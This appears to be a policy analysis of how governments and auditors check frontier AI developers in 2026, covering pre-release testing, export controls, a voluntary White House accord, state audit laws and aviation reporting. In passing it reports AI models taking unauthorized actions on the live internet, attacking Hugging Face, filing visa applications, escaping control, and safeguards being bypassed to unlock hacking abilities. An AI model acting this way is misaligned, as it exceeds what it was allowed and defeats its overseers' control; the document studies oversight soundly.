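The government has previously published much more than this. In late 2024 the US institute and its British counterpart issued joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1, covering biology, hacking and software development. The American testers disclosed that publicly known methods defeated Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases. In September 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Anyone can download those models,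 so CAISI didn't need an agreement with the company to test them.

Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on voluntary access. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues from the law firm Skadden, describes the institute's role in testing as more institutionalised than anything in the US order. The institute publishes research and some results on named models, but its December 2025 report pooled findings on more than 30 models and mostly didn't identify them. Readers can use such a report to follow the trend across the industry, but not to check one company's system card. Access also carries risk. During the institute's tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

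### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump had planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. He cancelled the event, telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. The earlier version would have given the government 90 days with a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that the final version allowed 30 days, after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony.

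Section 3 of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. Officials measure the model's "advanced cyber capabilities" with classified benchmarks.
3. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency.
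4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the general release could come considerably later. The order doesn't specify how long partners should have the model before the general release, or what happens if officials find something alarming.

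The benchmarks cover only hacking, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it has the Commerce Department consult on the process instead of helping to lead it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA probably knows more about hacking than any other part of the government. It also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own reason to want early access to a model that is good at hacking.

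The order makes access subject to "use" restrictions and to confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual-property and nondisclosure requirements. The officials who design the framework decide the wording of those terms. They may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to publish results or report to Congress. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on other laws or on any agreement it had signed.

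Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* notes that both the May draft and the final text rule out such an approval requirement. The order states that nothing in section 3 authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits only section 3, so the government keeps its powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

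### Anthropic's models go offline

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the department barring it from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department acted under export controls, which can apply to foreigners inside the United States, and the ban covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company said the ban was so broad that it had to switch off both models for everyone.

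Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying system, but Fable 5 has safeguards to keep users away from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details" of the security concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around the safeguards. Amazon researchers had found the method, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

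Anthropic believed that the method unlocked the hacking abilities in only one instance, and that it would also work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which faced no controls. It said applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with transparent rules and a technical basis.

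The government's letter contained nothing outsiders could weigh those claims against, so they speculated about motives. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who served briefly in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the directive was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had provoked the directive by describing its product as a weapon. A short technical finding from the government, even one that did not describe the method, would have helped settle whether the concern was real.

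The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by Reuters (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 was available worldwide again from 1 July, and Anthropic said it had clearance to release Mythos 5 to US organizations.

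In a milder case, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and postponed the full launch at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 26 June that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". The model came out on 9 July. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says the company and the government worked closely together before the launch. The public could tell from Altman's post and the launch date that officials had been involved, but not what they had tested or whether OpenAI had changed anything as a result. Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

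All of this happened before the framework was due on 1 August. Officials were influencing when companies could release models, and to whom, before they had finished the rules for doing so.

### The unpublished framework

On 4 August companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia reviewed the current draft of the framework at the White House. Forlini reported that the administration had no plans to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Smaller AI laboratories were also unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The large companies that attended can plan launches around the framework, which gives them an advantage over developers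 that haven't seen it.

There are reasonable arguments for keeping part of the process classified. Hacking benchmarks, like developers' own weapons questions, are less useful once published, and a hostile government might learn from the exact threshold which attacks worry the NSA. These concerns do not apply to most of what a framework would need to contain, such as how a company applies, how officials protect its trade secrets, and whether it can dispute a decision. The administration could publish those parts and keep the rest in a classified annex.

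In September a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trump to release the White House AI framework and argued that the government should develop it transparently (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Forlini could not establish whether the administration wanted secrecy for national security, to avoid outside comment, or for some other reason. The closest thing to an official answer came before the criticism, when Trump signed the order in June and the White House posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). If that were true, there would be less need to publish the rules. But over the next four weeks the government forced one company to withdraw two models and asked another to hold one back, which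 is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement.

### The White House accord

The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July led to a different kind of agreement. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The document, which Trump posted online, has one page of text and one page of signatures.

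The companies agreed that developers of frontier models should have "four layers" of controls and audits, described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, a company needs internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including on hacking, biology and chemistry. These controls must also keep models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that any problems get fixed. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

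The internal controls apply during training as well as deployment. They would therefore cover undeployed models like the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

As Mascellino describes the accord, none of its four layers involves giving officials a model, a test result or an audit report, and the auditor's findings go to the company's own board. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The text of the accord and the names of its signatories are public, but none of the layers commits a company to publish its auditor's findings or even to name the auditor.

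Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei's description seems more accurate, since the accord had no deadlines or penalties when he signed it.

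Trump assigned the follow-up to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its first action was a response to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). That week the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

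On 15 October the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), one of its vice chairs, the defence official Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Such a system could cover many events outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so a company that did not report such a problem would not be breaking any new legal duty.

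The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

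The dates are in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If it finishes those standards on the last permitted day, a board committee that meets on schedule will have almost no evidence of whether the controls work. The companies also set the standards themselves. Meeting the January deadline will therefore mainly show that a company has set up the required bodies, and outsiders will have to wait longer to learn whether a model is safer as a result.

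### How voluntary it is

Participation is voluntary. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the companies whose CAISI agreements NIST had announced by May. The June order sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part, but Levi and colleagues expect that they may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or becoming trusted partners.

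Anthropic has much less choice than that suggests. Lutnick tied lifting the export controls to commitments that included cooperation on future models, and every other American developer saw the department take a product off the market in an evening. When officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 the same month, the company could legally have refused but would have risked similar treatment. The government can get much of what a licensing system would give it, at least from companies that sell abroad or employ foreigners. But the companies don't get the protections a good licensing law would normally provide, such as published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal.

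The accord puts less pressure on companies, because officials would not notice at a product launch if a company had skipped anything the accord calls for. State law could make it more binding. If a large developer wrote the accord's promises into its California safety framework, its moral commitment would become a legal one. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an independent auditor could also face a deception case under consumer-protection law.

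Outsiders mostly see the government's conclusions, without the evidence behind them. The White House statement of 3 December included the government's assessment that recent discoveries about cryptography by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This is useful reassurance from people who have seen more of the evidence, but readers can't check it. Similarly, when a company launches a model after a government review, customers can't tell whether officials found nothing, found something that the company fixed, or ran out of time.

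CAISI or the NSA could clear up most of this uncertainty with a one-page notice for each released model. The notice would give the test dates and the subjects covered, and state whether the safeguards were off, whether the company released the version that officials tested, and whether officials asked for changes. It would contain no benchmark questions or trade secrets, and it would disclose less than the joint reports that the American and British institutes published in 2024.

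## Checking that a report is true

Officials can check a developer's scores by testing the model, but much of a safety report describes what the developer's staff did, which testing the model can't confirm. Suppose Heron's developer ran its virology test on Heron 2 three times, scored 38%, 44% and 46%, and published only the 38%, which is below its threshold of 41%. That score is accurate but selectively reported. Suppose the developer also falsely reported that it had applied every safeguard in its framework, when engineers had switched off the biology filter for one large customer for three weeks.

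The engineers who ran the test or changed the filter already know. An auditor could discover both problems from the test records and the filter's logs. A government tester might get a score of 45% and ask why the company reported 38%, but would learn nothing about the customer. Investigators could demand the company's internal messages, but only after someone had used the unfiltered model to cause harm.

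In 2025, Anthropic proposed requiring an executive to sign a certificate of compliance. The executive might then ask the right questions before signing. A signature doesn't uncover anything by itself, and would be most useful in court, where a company might otherwise claim that the people who wrote the report had never heard about the filter. ARI's blueprint would instead have each developer name an officer responsible for carrying out its framework.

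### Bans on false statements

Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, no frontier developer may make statements that are false or misleading in a material way about the catastrophic risks its models pose, or about what it does to manage them. A large frontier developer also may not make such statements about whether it is following its framework. The ban covers interviews and blog posts as well as formal reports.

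The exception for honest mistakes was a late addition, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. It applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A spokesperson who sincerely believed the filter was on, but never asked anyone, would meet only the good-faith condition. New York and Illinois use the same wording for the exception.

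| | California SB 53 | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any on catastrophic risk or its management; large developers' claims about following their frameworks | Same as California | Required subjects in the public model report |
| Must the developer know the statement is false? | No | No | Yes |
| Good-faith exception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who can face the fine | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | All frontier developers |
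| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Who can sue | State attorney general | State attorney general | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

The states' laws prohibit a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue from lying about catastrophic risk, but their fines apply only to large developers, which have more revenue than that. An attorney general would have to rely on some other law to punish the lie.

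The fines are small for the companies they apply to. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Under the FRONTIER Act, daily fines would add up for a false report that stayed online, but only if a court agreed that the violation continued each day. The company could argue that it made the statement only once, when it published the report. The threat of a lawsuit probably deters companies more than the fine does, because a lawsuit brings bad publicity and lets the state demand internal documents.

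These laws also make a company's promises enforceable. Suppose Heron's framework promises a biology filter on any model that might be over the virology threshold. Without SB 53, a prosecutor would probably have to argue that Heron had deceived its customers in order to punish it for breaking that promise. Under SB 53, switching off the filter would be a violation because it breaks the framework, and telling the public that the filter was on would be a second violation. The attorney general wouldn't have to show that the lapse hurt anyone or affected anyone's decision to buy.

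A company can reduce this legal risk by promising less and saying less. Commenters on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated how much the ban encourages this. One pointed out that developers already had reasons to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. Another thought the penalty did more good than harm as long as developers also had to describe the risk in enough detail, which he believed SB 53 probably required. The penalty's value does seem to depend on that condition, and SB 53 meets it only weakly, because a developer can arguably summarise a result as "acceptable". If the law required the score from every run of a test, Heron's developer would have to publish all three scores or lie about them.

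### Compliance and adequacy

An outside assessor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, which ARI calls compliance assurance, or whether the framework is good enough, which it calls adequacy assurance. At Heron's developer, a compliance auditor would check whether the company compared all three scores with its threshold and kept the filter on. An adequacy assessor would ask whether a written test can measure laboratory skill, and whether a filter that lets through 3% of harmful requests is strong enough.

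A finding that a company complied with its framework means little when the framework's promises are vague. ARI regards compliance as a technical question that government can delegate, and adequacy as a policy judgment that government should always make itself. The distinction is less clear when a framework is ambiguous. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose between OpenAI's and its critics' readings of the company's framework. That choice would have determined both whether OpenAI complied and how safe the release had to be.

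### The FRONTIER Act and Illinois

The bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives would require an annual auditor to check compliance and, for very large developers, licensed verifiers to assess adequacy. The bill calls these verifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs). The audit report would describe any material departure from the framework, explain the reasons and assess the company's internal controls.

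An IVO would need to convince the Under Secretary of Commerce that it was independent of the AI industry and that its methods were adequate. After it sent its assessment to the government and the company, the process would run as follows:

1. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will fix any problems.
2. The IVO has seven days to judge whether those fixes are enough.
3. The company sends the government its response, including the IVO's opinion, within 30 days of receiving the original assessment.

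If the IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model, within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another assessor reached the same result.

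The bill gives IVOs a strong reason to report problems. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended adequate fixes that the company failed to make. But people harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the IVO for carelessness. They could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence.

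This immunity might persuade firms to enter the market, since a small assessor could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster. ARI would allow some protection while government examiners also check the developer, but would withdraw it once the public relied mainly on the private assessor. That seems a better rule, because the protection would end when a careless assessment became most dangerous.

An act passed by the Illinois General Assembly will require annual audits from 2028. The auditor must check whether the developer complied with the section on frameworks, model reports, redactions and false statements. An Illinois auditor should therefore check whether each redaction was necessary, which outsiders have so far done only when a developer invited them. The federal audit would cover only the framework.

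However, the federal bill gives auditors clearer access, including to the company's staff and systems. Illinois promises "all materials reasonably necessary", which may not include interviews. Access matters because random checks rarely catch an isolated lapse. Suppose Heron's developer has 200 business customers, and an auditor checks the filter for 50 random combinations of a customer and a day. A year has 200 × 365 = 73,000 combinations, and the filter was off in 21 of them. The chance of finding the lapse is:

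1 − (1 − 21/73,000)^50 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4%

An auditor could find it in minutes by searching the log for every change to the filter. Under both texts, the company could make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents.

| | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor may see | Who receives the full result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act annual audit | Developer | Developer | Unredacted documents, records, staff and systems | Developer; the government probably gets a redacted copy |
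| FRONTIER Act IVO | Developer, from licensed firms | Developer, under rules that Commerce would write | Unredacted documents, records, staff and systems | Developer and Under Secretary, simultaneously |
| Illinois audit | Developer | Developer | Unredacted published documents and other necessary materials | Developer; the state gets a redacted copy |
| ARI blueprint | Government at first; later partly the developer | Public funding for government examiners; developers pay private assessors through a public fund | Models and safety practices | Government |

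The federal bill and the Illinois law both forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the audit's result. The FRONTIER Act has no such ban for IVOs, although Commerce could add one in its conflict-of-interest rules. The sponsors should copy the ban into the IVO section, because an IVO has more influence than an auditor over what happens to the company.

### ARI's government examiners

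ARI would have federal employees do all the examining at first. One group would test models against the government's standards and the danger thresholds in each developer's framework. Another would examine the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve's standing teams supervise the largest banks. The tests could show that a model had crossed a threshold without the company responding, and the examiners could find out whether the company had skipped a test.

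Private assessors would join in three phases, separately for each area of risk:

1. The government does all the examinations.
2. Each developer faces a government examination and one by an accredited private assessor that it chooses.
3. Two private assessors examine each developer, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government.

An area would move to private assessors only after an official certified that enough of them were available. Even in the third phase, the government would do some compliance examinations and make every judgment about adequacy. This would keep its staff skilled enough to repeat an assessor's work.

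Two examinations are useful mainly because officials can compare them. If the assessor that Heron's developer chose approved the filter and the other assessor found the three-week lapse, the regulator would investigate the difference. It might also withdraw an assessor's accreditation if it concluded that the assessor had acted in bad faith. Two firms that use the same weak test could still agree and both be wrong, which is a good reason for the government to keep testing too.

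### Anthropic's draft and OpenAI's support

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The draft would require frameworks, model reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and would override some state laws on the same subjects. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.

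Under the draft, an evaluator that found one of the imminent risks it lists would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to stop the model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls, and that risk met the state laws' casualty or damage threshold for catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order first, and a judge would review it later.

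In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The first point seems right, because an evaluator that only registers doesn't have to prove its independence or competence, while a licensed IVO does. The second also applies partly to the FRONTIER Act, because both texts limit other federal bodies' power to stop a model. Having to go to a judge first would still delay stopping a model that was already causing harm.

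An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies" and said the company had advocated them since June. Four days after Politico's report, *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company as on the defensive. On the same day, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would revise the draft.

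OpenAI's position has moved closer to the FRONTIER Act. On 9 September it asked Congress for common protocols for testing and independent assessment (Stanciuc, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, 2026). It also backed four California bills, two of which Governor Newsom had signed the day before. The bills' subjects included independent evaluation and standards for auditors.

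The following week OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told lawmakers that the company supported the bill's proposal for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for such a federal mandate. OpenAI backed parts of the bill and remains free to oppose others. It could also still lobby over who chooses the auditor and who reads the findings.

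### Employees who report problems

Employees often know about a problem long before an auditor arrives. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe that they are revealing a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

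If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem. They must share the reports with their directors every quarter, except that a director doesn't see a report that accuses them.

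SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably cover the engineer who runs Heron's biology filter. They probably wouldn't cover a salesperson who learned that a customer had got the filter switched off, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect a report that the company had broken SB 53. Legislators removed contractors from the act's protections before passing it, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. This excludes people whom a company may hire specifically to look for problems. The act's list of people who can receive protected reports doesn't include journalists.

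Illinois copied most of these rules and added its emergency management agency as a recipient. But the clause meant to keep employees' reports out of public records cites the wrong section of the act, and legislators should correct the citation before anyone relies on the clause. Neither the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act nor the FRONTIER Act has a whistleblower section.

A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but extended them to contractors. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) prefer this standard to California's.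 Under the federal standard, an engineer who feared that a model could help someone kill ten people could report the danger without arguing that more than 50 might die.

Legal protection won't persuade everyone to speak. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes.

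Bot Mutiny notes that David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for new models, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI says it continues to improve its safety measures. Someone in Robinson's former job would know what a company had left out of its reports, so a regulator could learn a lot by interviewing that person confidentially.

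### Subpoenas and lawsuits

Government investigators can demand material that no routine report contains. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation it began that summer into possible consumer-protection violations. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

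Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency was using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

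Investigators can learn things from testimony that documents don't show. An investigator could ask Heron's executives who chose which virology score to publish, whether anyone objected, and what they knew on the day of release, then check their answers against draft reports and internal messages. The figure of more than 80 losses of control in California's November complaint against OpenAI came from the state's inquiry, and no routine report had to include it.

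A subpoena doesn't guarantee a full answer, and California is dissatisfied with the answers it got from OpenAI. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order the company to produce more, but that could take months or years. Investigations also usually start after something has gone wrong. If companies conclude that admitting to an incident leads to subpoenas, they may admit to fewer incidents.

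### Too few assessors, paid by the companies they assess

The technology trade group CCIA objected to the Illinois audits because no credible system of independent auditors existed yet, according to Tech Jack Solutions. ARI, which wants much stricter regulation, agrees that there is no healthy market of private assessors. Demand for auditors is already growing because the companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

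The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage in a risky way. Very large developers would get a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licensed one with room for a client, so the duty would never begin if no firm qualified. The Government Accountability Office would report to Congress every year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so legislators would at least know about the problem. ARI's plan is safer because government examiners would start work without waiting for a private market, though the government would have to compete with developers for the same experts.

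Developers who choose and pay their assessors also create a conflict of interest. An assessor with three equal clients would lose a third of its income if one left. Knowing that a harsh report might send a client to a competing assessor, it would have a reason to be lenient even if nobody offered a bribe or tied its fee to the result.

ARI proposes that developers pay private assessors through a fund run by the regulator. It would also limit how much of an assessor's revenue could come from one developer, rotate assessors, and restrict people from moving between developers and the organisations that examine them. A fund alone wouldn't remove the conflict of interest if the developer could still choose another assessor the next year. Assigning the assessor would address this more directly, but ARI would do that for only one of the two private assessors, and only in its third phase.

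The small number of developers also makes a strict revenue limit hard to meet. An assessor whose only income was equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its revenue from each, which would break a 10% limit. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market. Strict rules on changing jobs could also exclude qualified people, because many of those who know how to examine a frontier developer learned by working for one.

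Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest before its first audits in 2028 by choosing the auditor itself from a list of qualified firms and having the developer pay. The state would have to amend its law, but wouldn't need to hire its own examiners.

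## Evidence from aviation, banking, chemicals and medicine

California has collected confidential filings from AI developers for less than a year, which is too short to show whether the filings reduce risk. Aviation, banking, chemicals and medicine have used public and confidential reporting for decades, so researchers have had time to study the results.

### Aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

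The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily send it accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA runs the system to separate the people who report lapses from those who enforce the rules, as the pilots' association AOPA explains.

The FAA also offers limited immunity to people who report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. It won't fine or suspend a pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, provided the event involved no crime, accident or lack of competence and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation, but it can't use the report in an enforcement case unless the report concerns an accident or a crime (NASA, 2016).

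Two analysts screen each report within five working days. If they see a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter. Staff then remove identifying details, add selected reports to a public database and destroy the originals. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the accounts.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By April 2026 it had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The results are often small and practical. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. NASA says the reports also contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. These examples are good evidence that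 people use the reports, but they can't show how many accidents the reports prevented, which NASA calls unknowable.

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The collision exposed the limits of the whole arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, later reviewed six reporting systems. The counts below come from its *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

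| System | Who reports | Who could read the reports | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's system | Anyone in aviation, voluntarily | The public, without names | 33 from 1988 to 2024 |
| FAA near-collision database | Pilots and controllers | The public, until updates stopped in 2021 | 30 near collisions of any kind from 1987 to March 2021 |
| Airline safety programs | Mostly pilots, voluntarily | Airlines; an FAA data-sharing program | 85 from February 2020 to October 2024 |
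| Controllers' safety program | Controllers, voluntarily | FAA | 26 from 2011 to August 2023 |
| Mandatory occurrence reports | Controllers | FAA | 90 from March 2013 to March 2024 |
| Army near-miss system | Army personnel, voluntarily | Army | None from October 2019 to February 2025 |

The airlines' confidential programs produced about 18 reports a year, while the NASA database contains about one a year. NASA publishes only a selection, which explains part of the gap.

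Radar recorded far more close encounters, with 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial airplane near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In 85 of those, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. But the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter and did not routinely add up the figures. The airline, the pilots' union and the controllers' union all told investigators that they had not identified a heightened risk of collision there.

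Cockpit systems don't give urgent collision warnings below 900 feet, and the helicopters were crossing beneath landing jets at lower altitudes than that. The systems gave 13.9 urgent warnings per 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally, so an official who checked this common indicator would have felt reassured. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA also failed to act on recommendations from local controllers. Price's presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026), adds that managers had not fostered a good safety culture and that staff feared retaliation for raising problems.

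Removing names protects reporters in aviation because the system gets more than 100,000 reports a year from people at many employers. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so an account of agents breaking out of a hacking test would probably identify the company even with its name removed. The FAA's promise also protects an individual's licence, whereas under the AI incident laws the company files the report. H.R. 9477 limits the use of reports for enforcement, which makes it closer to the FAA's approach than the state laws are. Pilots usually report on flights that have landed, but a developer may be reporting on a model that is still running, in which case officials need to know whose it is.

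### Banking

US examiners rate each bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure), and the bank may not publish its rating. Regulators have argued that this secrecy keeps bankers frank with examiners, and *Disclosure of stress test results* examines that argument. For the largest banks, the Federal Reserve also publishes stress test results, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession.

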